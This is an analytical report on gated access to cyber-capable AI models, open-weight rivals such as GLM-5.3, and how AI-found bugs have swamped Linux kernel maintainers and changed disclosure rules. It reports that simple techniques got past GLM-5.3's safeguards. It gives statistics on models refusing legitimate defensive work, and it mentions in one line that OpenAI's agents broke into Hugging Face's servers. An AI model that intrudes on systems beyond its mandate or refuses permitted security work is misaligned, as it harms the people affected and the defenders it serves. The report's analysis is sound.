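OpenAI's rival Anthropic made the argument for limiting access to vetted defenders in April, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic assumed that models this capable would soon reach people who would misuse them, and that the partners could use the time before then to fix flaws. Early on, the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an outsider crash any machine running it. Human reviewers had missed it for 27 years. Somebody with a capable model would probably have found it eventually, so giving defenders the model first gave them a chance to fix the flaw before an attacker found it.

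OpenAI and Google, which also sell access to their models, agree. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" for defenders, and Google describes an "adaptation window" (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the head start works, citing more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found by Glasswing's members. That figure counts discoveries, and users are safer only after the vulnerabilities are repaired. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without restricted models. It cites the security company Aisle, which claimed that its own AI tools beat Mythos in several tests. If unrestricted tools are nearly as good, the restriction does little harm to the excluded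 defenders, but it also gives the vetted ones little head start, because attackers can use those tools too.

### Refusals

Defenders also want special access because ordinary models refuse legitimate work. In August, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests that month, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for ordinary users and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

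OpenAI designed this test to measure willingness, so a completed request may still contain a poor answer. The test also predates GPT-6 Cyber.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. SpecterOps sells attack tests and belongs to OpenAI's partner program, and OpenAI published the quote in its own announcement, so it is a testimonial from a business partner.

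Hugging Face is a better example. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, the company wanted an AI model to help it investigate, but the safeguards on leading American models got in the way. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face benefits from this story because it distributes open models, but the refusals did delay its investigation of a real break-in.

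The best reply is that an investigator who needs to read an attacker's code doesn't need a model that writes new attacks. Refusals are therefore a strong argument for giving defensive tiers to almost anyone who can prove who they are, but a weaker one for wide access to GPT-6 Cyber, which mainly helps people who are paid to break into systems.

### How vetting can fail

OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, both from customers who misuse them and from the models' own misbehavior. Approved accounts may also be stolen. Britain's NCSC has already blamed illegal resellers of model access for some of this autumn's attacks, and access to a restricted model would presumably sell for more. The labs defend against theft mainly by limiting how long stolen credentials work. Anthropic makes its approved customers replace API keys at least every seven days, so a thief who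 takes one at a random moment has three or four days on average to use it.

A dishonest applicant is harder to stop. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes how Anthropic's model Claude blocked a researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher three hours later. Based on the first people approved, it suggests that Anthropic was looking for published work tied to a known organization. That is a sensible check, but it measures reputation, so it would let through a respected consultant with gambling debts and might exclude a talented nineteen-year-old who fixes bugs under a pseudonym. When the customer is a company, the lab also has to rely on it to choose trustworthy staff.

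Even an honest customer creates a risk by finding flaws, because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities is valuable to anyone who steals it. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it and attack users who haven't installed it.

Vetting can still hinder criminals, because one who must steal an account or invent a career has more to do than one who can simply sign up, and is more likely to get caught. Releasing the model to everyone would also depend on safeguards that may not be good enough. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model.

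### Who gets in at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic replaced its single level of special access with three tiers in October. Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* set out these rules:

| | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organizations and individuals, including maintainers | Testing firms and companies' own attack teams | Teams authorized to test systems such as power grids | Governments, infrastructure operators and other approved organizations |
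| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized attack tests, exploit development | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Finding and fixing flaws, authorized attack simulation, malware analysis |
| Who may use it | No default limit on users | Up to 75 people | Up to 25 people | Internal security teams only |
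| What is monitored | Anthropic keeps data and people review safety alerts, with some exemptions | The same | The same | Customers must track their employees' access and use |

Google's program began with more than 650 partners, while only a handful of customers first received GPT-6 Cyber. But Google first offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it promoted as cheap to run. According to Shao, Google has since begun offering vetted defenders its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, without its cyber guardrails.

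Anthropic's monitoring rules look stricter than Google's published rules, which leave customers to track their own employees, so a dishonest customer would be monitoring itself. However, Anthropic lets organizations with an existing exemption use the program without data retention. If one of them misused the model, Anthropic would find it harder to work out what had happened.

Politics also affects who gets access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Anthropic's Specialized tier. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police, and it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them will sometimes exclude a competent defender because of its clients or the country it works in.

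### Small teams and unpaid maintainers

Z.ai has made the most direct case against restricting access. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few providers of closed models. Z.ai has promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to its model for defensive work. It also wants to win customers from those providers, but its argument could still be right. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies depend on and have no security department to apply for access.

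The American labs have responded with funding. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in Daybreak credits, and Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The labs also say small organizations can get help through a supplier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how partners such as Accenture and Cisco use the models on their clients' behalf without giving those clients access. This may suit a regional hospital that can afford consultants, but it does less for a volunteer who can't.

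Anthropic comes closer to addressing the complaint. An individual maintainer can apply for its Defense tier on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, for defensive tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of approved Daybreak Red customers, so probably few volunteers can use it to work out which bug reports are dangerous.

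### What GLM-5.3 found

Restricting access also achieves less if attackers can download a similar model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run privately. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after it published the weights.

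With the model came a public ledger of flaws that Z.ai credits to its GLM models. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the totals on 18 August:

- The ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects.
- It rated 1,097 of them critical or high.
- Z.ai had published details of 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret.
- One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364, or 56%.

TechSpot (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3 had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities, but that figure combines critical and high-severity flaws and covers more than one GLM model. Outsiders could examine only the 2% that Z.ai had disclosed, so most of the total is a claim they could not check, made by a company with a product to promote. However, responsible disclosure also requires keeping flaws secret until they are fixed.

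The ledger is decent evidence that defenders can find flaws in widely used software without GPT-6 Cyber. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable. OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws all had working root exploits, whereas a finding in Z.ai's ledger need not have one. Writing exploits is also where GLM-5.3 is weakest. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports these scores against Anthropic's Mythos 5:

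| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Building exploits | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

With two hours for each ExploitGym task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869, only 25 more than it solved in a third of the time. Z.ai's own table shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving 216 in two hours. OpenAI ranks GPT-5.6-Cyber above Sol on this test and GPT-6 Cyber well above both. The versions of the test differ, but GLM-5.3 is clearly some way behind GPT-6 Cyber at building attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

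### How soon open models could catch up

Barry writes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI compared the older GLM-5.2, from June, with Anthropic models released the previous November and February, which implies a gap of four to seven months. AISI, which does not sell models, also sees the gap as time for defenders to act.

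Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber about as skilled as Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model of that standard would arrive between January and April 2027, roughly two to five months after GPT-6 Cyber's release. This projection is uncertain. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacks the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model. But Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, so a big gain in hacking skill doesn't always require a new base model.

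In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private AI agents could transform many parts of the criminal economy at once. When a criminal runs a model on a private machine, there is no account to close and no company sees the requests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude's. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Z.ai itself had conceded that it would lose control of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites early tests of other open models to suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat. The British and American tests it mentions were of Kimi K3, in July, so they are poor evidence about a model announced in August.

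Saxe is probably right that open models are the more urgent problem for most organizations. But temporarily restricting GPT-6 Cyber can still help if defenders use the time well.

### When the lead is long enough

Early access favors defenders when their lead over attackers is longer than the time they need to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. Suppose that attackers get an equally good model 150 days after defenders do. One group of defenders is protecting a web browser and another a hospital scanner that contains open-source code. All the numbers here are invented:

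| Days needed to | Browser | Hospital scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Find and prove the flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Write and publish the fix | 14 | 60 |
| Add the fix to the manufacturer's product | 0 | 45 |
| Install it on nearly every machine | 7 | 90 |
| **Total** | **31** | **205** |
| **Compared with a 150-day lead** | **119 days to spare** | **55 days late** |

The same model and the same lead protect the browser's users but not the hospitals. Suppose the maintainers of the scanner's code also get the model, and it cuts their work from 60 days to 25. The total falls to 170 days, which is still 20 days too long, because most of the delay comes after the maintainers finish. The manufacturer and the hospitals would also have to move faster.

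The lead can also shrink. If GPT-6 Cyber's lead is only 60 days, the browser is still safe with 29 days to spare, but if a thief gets into an approved account on day 20, the browser's users are exposed for 11 days.

Publishing the scanner's fix also creates a risk. The repaired code becomes public on day 70, and from then on an attacker with a weaker model could find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. The hospitals don't finish installing the fix until day 205. If attackers would never have found the flaw on their own, the defenders' early discovery leaves those hospitals worse off for up to 135 days.

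## What AI bug discovery has done to open-source maintainers' workload

Open-source maintainers have to deal with the flaws AI models find in their software, whichever company made the model. Linux kernel developers fixed and catalogued about four times as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025. AI tools seem to account for most of the increase, and most of the bugs are minor. AI has sped up finding bugs far more than handling them, and some maintainers say they can't keep up.

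### The path of a bug report

The print program's two maintainers had one report to deal with, and the student who sent it worked with them on the fix. If students with AI tools sent them several reports a week, they would have to take each one through the same steps.

Someone first has to read each bug report and decide whether it describes a security problem. This used to be a small task even for the Linux kernel, whose private security mailing list received two or three reports a week two years ago. In 2026 the list has been getting five to ten a day, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), which is at least eleven times as many.

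The maintainers then check whether they already know about the bug. People who run similar tools on the same code tend to find the same mistakes, and they can't see each other's private emails, so the maintainers have to match up the reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained in May of "enormous duplication" and called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, *linux head says ai tools are great*, 2026). A language model can do much of the comparing, but wrongly closing a report as a duplicate leaves a real flaw open, so it is worth having a person check.

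The next step is reproduction, making the bug happen again on a test machine. AI has probably changed this step the most: OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws in 30 hours. But someone still has to check the results. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini used Anthropic's Claude to find a 23-year-old kernel bug, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini was holding back several hundred more possible bugs for lack of time to check them, not wanting to send maintainers "potential slop". A less careful finder sends everything and leaves the checking to maintainers. In May Torvalds described people who file a "drive-by" report and never answer questions about it, and warned that large numbers of such reports can burn out small teams, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*.

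A model can also draft a fix quickly, but a maintainer then has to judge whether it removes the cause of the bug without breaking anything else. The student's patch, for example, stopped older printers from working. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) reports that in September the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman advised a conference audience to assume that half of AI-written patches are wrong and to ask the senders how they tested them. It also describes Sashiko, an AI reviewer that reads patches posted to kernel mailing lists and produced more than 170,000 reviews in its first six months. In a test on 1,000 old bugs that human reviewers had missed, Sashiko caught just over half, so it is useful as a second reviewer, but a patch that passes may still be wrong. It also sometimes reports bugs that don't exist,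 which maintainers then have to check.

The fix then has to reach a version that people run. Developers usually repair the newest code first and then copy the fix into older releases, which they call backporting. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from its released versions. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy, including for attackers.

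Finally, distributors have to package the new version and administrators have to install it. AI can help with testing, but people still have to tell each other about upcoming fixes. Copy Fail was a serious kernel flaw that attackers exploited in 2026. Techzine's *It’s raining Linux vulnerabilities* reports that the kernel's security team had already patched it without an announcement by the time anyone notified the distributors' private mailing list. The discoverer of a related flaw, Dirty Frag, had to publish in a hurry because an outsider had worked out the problem from an unannounced fix. Exploits are arriving faster, but Kroah-Hartman considers people who don't update their systems the bigger problem.

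### From invented bugs to real ones

In 2025, the Linux kernel's security team was receiving AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist, which were a nuisance but tolerable. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman joked that it had been "0 days" since the last hallucinated report and said they averaged about one a week.

By 2026 most AI reports had something real behind them. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a set of slides, wrote that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time, which presumably leaves them right in the other three quarters. But a report can be correct and still be of little use. Kroah-Hartman obtained the raw data behind a claim that Anthropic's Mythos had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities, and Rupture Brief Tech gives the breakdown:

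| What the report turned out to be | Reports |
|---|---|
| A crash with no further detail | 24 |
| Not a bug | 14 |
| Based on fabricated data | 3 |
| A real bug that developers had already fixed | 15 |
| A real bug that still needed attention | 26, including 6 duplicates |

The rows add up to 82, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' poor arithmetic. Only three reports relied on fabricated data, and about half described real bugs, but many of those bugs were already known or duplicates. Others fell outside the kernel's threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to resist, including seven that required someone to load a maliciously crafted disk image. The batch led to 10 fixes.

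Kernel developers merge slightly more than ten patches an hour, so Rupture Brief Tech equates the batch with about an hour of the community's work. This comparison may undervalue the fixes, since a security fix can matter more than an average patch. It also leaves out the time someone spent reading 79 reports to find the 10 that mattered.

People who use AI to find bugs can sort the findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Volunteers might otherwise have had to deal with the rest.

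### How a backlog grows

A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers can finish them:

backlog after *t* weeks = *B* + (*r* − *f*) × *t*

Here *B* is the number of reports already waiting, *r* is the number that arrive each week, and *f* is the number maintainers finish each week, which depends on how much time they have and how long each report takes.

Suppose the print program's two maintainers can spend 12 hours a week on security reports between them. A false report takes one hour to rule out and a duplicate half an hour. A real bug takes four hours, or two if it comes with a good draft fix. All of these numbers are invented:

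| | Mostly false reports | Mostly real reports | Mostly real, with good draft fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week (*r*) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| False reports | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hours needed per week | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Reports finished per week (*f*) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Backlog after 26 weeks | 0 | 104 | 0 |

The maintainers could cope when most reports were false, but they fall behind when the reports become more accurate, partly because there are more reports and partly because a real bug takes longer to deal with than a false report. Good draft fixes let them keep up again, but a draft that turns out to be wrong could take them more time than it saves.

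In the middle column, the maintainers handle 60% of the reports that arrive, so they fix about 2.4 real bugs a week instead of one. That is a 140% increase, but 104 reports are waiting after six months. In practice, the maintainers would probably handle the most serious reports first, which would make the backlog less dangerous without shortening it.

Sashiko has produced a backlog of this kind. While reviewing patches, it reported about 5,000 bugs in the surrounding code that nobody had set out to fix. They are in a separate database that maintainers can search for their own parts of the kernel, but nobody has time to maintain it. Some of the reports are presumably false, and someone would have to check them to find out which.

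### What the kernel's CVE count measures

Kernel developers assign a CVE number to a bug after they have fixed it. They assign the numbers broadly, because the kernel runs on so many kinds of machine that almost any mistake in it might affect someone's security. The CVE count therefore doesn't include reports still in the queue, or the hours that maintainers spend on duplicates and false alarms.

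A chart that Kroah-Hartman published in August shows roughly 500 CVEs for each kernel version from 6.9, released in May 2024, to 6.19, released in early 2026. The number then rose sharply. Tom's Hardware reads the chart as showing more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2, while Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives about 1,200 and nearly 2,000 for the same versions. By the autumn, developers were fixing 33 CVEs a day, or about 2,100 over a nine-week release cycle.

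The annual totals show a similar rise. Developers had assigned 9,787 CVEs in 2026 by 30 November, compared with 2,667 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 10,700, four times the previous year's.

A change in counting can also raise CVE totals. Techzine cites a finding that the kernel received more CVEs in the first 16 days of 2025 than in all of 2020. AI probably had little to do with that, since the kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, much more freely than they had been assigned before. The same policy was in place throughout 2025 and 2026, so the latest rise probably does reflect more fixes. TechSpot attributes most of the recent discoveries to AI tools, which is plausible, but Kroah-Hartman's table of CVEs does not separate bugs found with AI from the rest.

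On 8 December Kroah-Hartman published a broader comparison with 2025, which showed accepted kernel changes up 40%, bug fixes up 200% and security fixes up 500%. If these figures all cover the same code, bug fixes' share of accepted changes has slightly more than doubled since 2025. Kroah-Hartman did not define a security fix, and the 500% rise is well above the rise in CVEs, so the two figures must measure different things.

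Tom's Hardware's headline applied the phrase "completely overwhelmed" to CVEs, but Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, had used it about patches. Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch of networking changes (216 to 324) were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications prompted by AI. Somebody had to review each of these, and many would never appear in a count of vulnerabilities.

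### How dangerous the extra bugs are

Most of the newly catalogued bugs are not urgent. In July, Alsawaf (2026), who works for the Linux distributor CIQ, sorted all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of that month and posted the results to the public mailing list oss-security as *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*. None needed an industry-wide emergency patch. Nine got a detailed write-up because they could be serious on particular systems, such as servers that run untrusted virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

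The other 472 show how broadly the kernel team assigns CVEs. One bug made a performance counter give wrong readings. Another crashed the machine at startup, but only on kernels built with an unusual option.

Claude models sorted the CVEs for about $192. A cheap model ruled out 214 from their descriptions alone. Other models read the code of the fixes and ruled out another 204, and the strongest model examined the remaining 63. The later checks reversed two earlier ratings, and Alsawaf warns that a single pass is not reliable.

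The list also gives "already fixed upstream" as a reason not to worry about some flaws, including one that might let an attacker gain more control of a machine running virtual machines. That is a poor reason, because it applies to kernel CVEs in general and many machines won't have the fix yet.

Alsawaf's models also rated exploitability mainly by reading code, while OpenAI's agents tried to build the attacks. Some flaws rated borderline in the triage might prove more serious if someone tried hard to exploit them. The triage is good evidence that a typical kernel CVE is minor, but weaker evidence that none of the 481 was dangerous.

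Even minor CVEs create work, because each distributor has to decide which ones affect its customers. Alsawaf complained that the standard severity scores are little help. Copy Fail, which attackers later used, scored only 7.8 out of 10. Developers can sometimes avoid the work by deleting code. Earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and all the kernel's support for ISDN, an old digital telephone standard. The deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs.

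### OpenAI's findings beside one release

OpenAI's November study looks less overwhelming next to these totals. The 304 critical findings OpenAI disclosed to kernel maintainers equal 15% to 20% of the CVEs in version 7.2, depending on which reading of the chart is right. Developers fix 33 CVEs a day, so they would fix that many in a little over nine days. But 304 is still a lot for a single reporter, more than half of what the kernel used to fix in an entire release.

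OpenAI's findings are probably much more serious than the average CVE, since its agents built root exploits for 948 flaws. They should waste less of the maintainers' time than the Mythos batch did, because people at OpenAI checked findings before sending them. Duplicate reports may still be a problem, because developers were already publicly discussing about a third of the 948 flaws.

OpenAI wrote that maintainers were "moving quickly" to patch the flaws. The maintainers do not seem to have commented publicly on the study. In a kernel announcement four days after the study came out, Torvalds credited AI with many of the latest fixes but did not name the tools.

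### A smaller project with two serious flaws

The kernel has far more people than most open-source projects. PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, has a smaller team. Two critical vulnerabilities kept that team and several companies busy for two months in 2026. OpenAI describes how the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while companies including Cloudflare prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public.

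Kernel developers would have fixed about 2,000 CVEs in the same two months. The comparison shows that a bug count is a poor measure of the work involved, though it is not a good way to judge either team's speed. A single flaw that exposes a large part of the web may need more coordination than hundreds of bugs in old drivers. Even this small case included a duplicate, because the flaw had two finders.

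PHP got help because its flaws were critical and so many websites depend on it. The print program's maintainers could not expect Cloudflare to help them. A modest rise in reports may do more harm to a project that size than the much larger rise has done to Linux.

### Whether the load has peaked

Torvalds has been fairly optimistic about AI bug-hunting, even while complaining about the reports. In May he called it "short-term pain" that would leave the software better in the long run. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that by August the test versions of new kernels had become unusually large, which he called a "new normal" and attributed to AI review tools.

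On 8 November Torvalds said that Alexei Starovoitov, the maintainer of BPF, had noticed that developers were now fixing its bugs faster than new reports came in. BPF is a part of the kernel that lets people run small, checked programs inside it. Torvalds thought the tide might be "starting to turn", but added that most other areas had not reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026).

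Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* took this to mean that the flood of reports may be settling, but the remark implies only that *f* has overtaken *r* in BPF. That shrinks the backlog there even if *r* is still rising. The headline also says that BPF had more "AI-written fixes" than bug reports, but Torvalds did not say which patches AI had written.

A week earlier, Torvalds had finished collecting new code for version 7.4 of the kernel, with a record 19,671 changes, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). AI may be only part of the reason. Torvalds suggested that developers may also have hurried to get their work into 7.4 because people expect it to be a long-term release, Rudra (2026) reported in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*. Automated edits also accounted for much of the first test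 version's size.

Kroah-Hartman is more pessimistic than Torvalds about the workload, but not about the danger. In the slides, he advised developers to "ignore the doom marketing" and compared the current wave to the arrival of earlier automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to make it crash. On the last slide, he predicted "a rough 18 months", which would run until at least January 2028.

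Some people may leave sooner. In November a reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code stepped down because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches, and warned that "we're only at the start of this", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Experienced reviewers are hard to replace, and each one who leaves lowers *f* while reports keep coming in.

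## How disclosure rules and help for maintainers have changed

In response to the flood of AI-found bugs, Linux kernel developers have since May told people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public. On 29 November they reworked their reporting guide and expanded that rule. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits are lending engineers to other open-source projects, although by early November those projects had accepted fixes for only 23% of the issues reported to them. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, is moving to kernel updates every two weeks.

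### The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

The student in the print-program example told the maintainers privately and kept quiet until the fix was ready. A student who found a kernel bug with AI would now post the fix publicly straight away. The rule first appeared in guidance by the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, which Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* summarized. Tarreau also wrote the November update, a set of 14 patches to the guide. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, describes what a reporter now has to do:

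- **In public:** post the fix and a description of the bug. The commit message, a note explaining the change to the code, must leave out how to exploit the bug.
- **In private:** send the maintainers the full report and a reproducer, which is code that triggers the bug, with a pointer to the public fix.

According to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*, this applies even to serious flaws. But the update is less of a step toward openness than some headlines suggest, such as Antipov's (2026) *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* ("Found a hole in Linux with AI? Forget about secrecy"). Under the June version of the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the report went to a public list and only the reproducer stayed private. The November version keeps both private and publishes the fix.

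Other changes are meant to reduce the number of bad reports. Newcomers must send a single report and wait for approval before sending more. Developers won't process a report that gives the affected version only as "latest mainline". Tarreau also removed the security team's address from two other documents because he suspected that some people had found it there and never read the guide.

### What has to happen within seven days

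None of the seven-day limits requires maintainers to fix a bug within a week. The one that made the news applies to reporters, as Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains. The limits work like this:

| Situation | Who has to act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers or the security team ask about a report | The reporter, within seven days | They will probably drop the report if no answer comes |
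| Nobody replies to a report for a week | The reporter | The reporter can resend it, with a copy to the security team |
| A fix for a secret bug is ready, but someone wants a delay | Kernel developers | They publish within seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases |

In June the guide asked reporters only to respond "promptly", so their deadline is new. It's a little harsh, because a flaw can still be real if the reporter stops replying. But maintainers often can't resolve a report without the reporter's help, and they have many other reports to read.

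The limit on secrecy dates back to at least 2018, when the Linux kernel 4.18 documentation stated that developers expected to release a fix about seven days after a report. Under the June rules, the seven days start only once a good fix exists, so a bug can stay secret for more than a week while people work on it. Developers treat AI-found bugs as public from the start, so the delay doesn't apply to them.

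### When secrecy stops working

Tarreau justifies the rule by saying that AI-found bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", often on the same day. Keeping such a bug secret therefore mainly delays the fix. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished in April, Tarreau wrote that the security list was getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. OpenAI's Linux search also supports his argument, since developers were already publicly discussing about a third of the 948 flaws it found.

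The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *k* other people are searching the same code, and each has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw while it is secret. The chance that none of them finds it is (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Each searcher's chance of finding the flaw | Nobody finds it, 10 searchers | Nobody finds it, 50 searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
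| 20% | 11% | Under 0.01% |

An embargo makes sense in the top row, at least with ten searchers, and is nearly pointless in the bottom one.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so one person's failure is no evidence about anyone else's chances. Real searchers often use the same few models, which tend to find and miss the same flaws. Suppose a search with these models has a 20% chance of finding each flaw in one half of all flaws, and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average chance is 10%, so the formula gives a 35% chance that ten searchers all miss a flaw. The correct figure for a randomly chosen flaw is 55%, because all ten searchers always miss the flaws that the models can't find.

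But a flaw that someone has just found with one of these models must be one of the easy ones, not a random one, so its chance of staying secret is only 11%. This strengthens the kernel developers' argument, as long as other people have the same tools.

In *Documentation*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, one developer argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is not secret. Another thought this "only 99.9% true", because luck and skill with the tools also matter. But GPT-6 Cyber is not widely shared, and a $1.2 million search with an unreleased model is hardly standard. OpenAI counted 588 of the Linux flaws found in that search as previously unknown. A short embargo might have protected users from some of them, but the kernel's rule covers any bug found with AI help.

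It also matters how many of the other searchers are criminals. If only two of the 50 are, and each has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, there is a 64% chance that neither does. The duplicate reports show that AI-found flaws are easy to find again, but they come from people who tell the maintainers, so they don't show how many criminals are looking. Tarreau's claim in the guide that secrecy "would protect nobody" is therefore too strong.

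Kernel developers also disliked embargoes long before AI could find bugs. Torvalds (2008) wrote of security fixes, "I don't embargo them." He now has a better argument against embargoes because of the duplicates.

### What a public fix tells attackers

The main objection to the rule is that a public fix shows attackers where to look before users can install it. Leaving the exploit out of the commit message helps only slightly. *The core issue* (PaXTeam, 2008) argued that attackers would spot the bugs in commits whatever the messages said. Attackers can now have a model read the commits. Alsawaf's triage of 481 kernel CVEs cost about $192, or 40 cents each, and an attacker could presumably do something similar.

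The two PHP flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, show both the value and the limits of secrecy. Kelley (2026), in *Speeding Up Patching*, gives the dates:

- **August:** The finders report the flaws privately.
- **17 October:** Amazon detects an attempt to exploit them.
- **20 October:** Both flaws leak publicly. More attempts follow about 12 hours later, though none succeeds in running code on a target.
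- **21 October:** The patches come out.

Secrecy had already failed against at least one attacker, who knew about the flaws before the leak, but it seems to have kept most attackers away for about two months. The delay gave companies time to prepare protections for websites, and it was probably worthwhile for a rare flaw that exposes much of the web.

Publishing a flaw without a fix is more dangerous than publishing the two together. In October the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, apparently posted several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list by mistake, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Two of them scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and could have let an outsider run code on a machine. The kernel's rule reduces this danger by putting the fix in the public message,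 although attackers can still read the fix before maintainers have accepted it.

Public fixes also get better testing. Rudra points out that automated tests and the AI reviewer Sashiko check many of the patches on the public lists. A patch sent privately misses those checks and ends up on the lists anyway.

The rule is probably right for most AI-found bugs, because they are rarely severe and ordinary tools can find them too. It is harder to defend for a dangerous flaw that only a restricted model has found. Someone in the mailing-list thread suggested keeping a bug private if its finder had built a full exploit. That was a reasonable test when exploits took weeks of skilled work, but OpenAI's agents built them for all 948 flaws.

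### Patch the Planet

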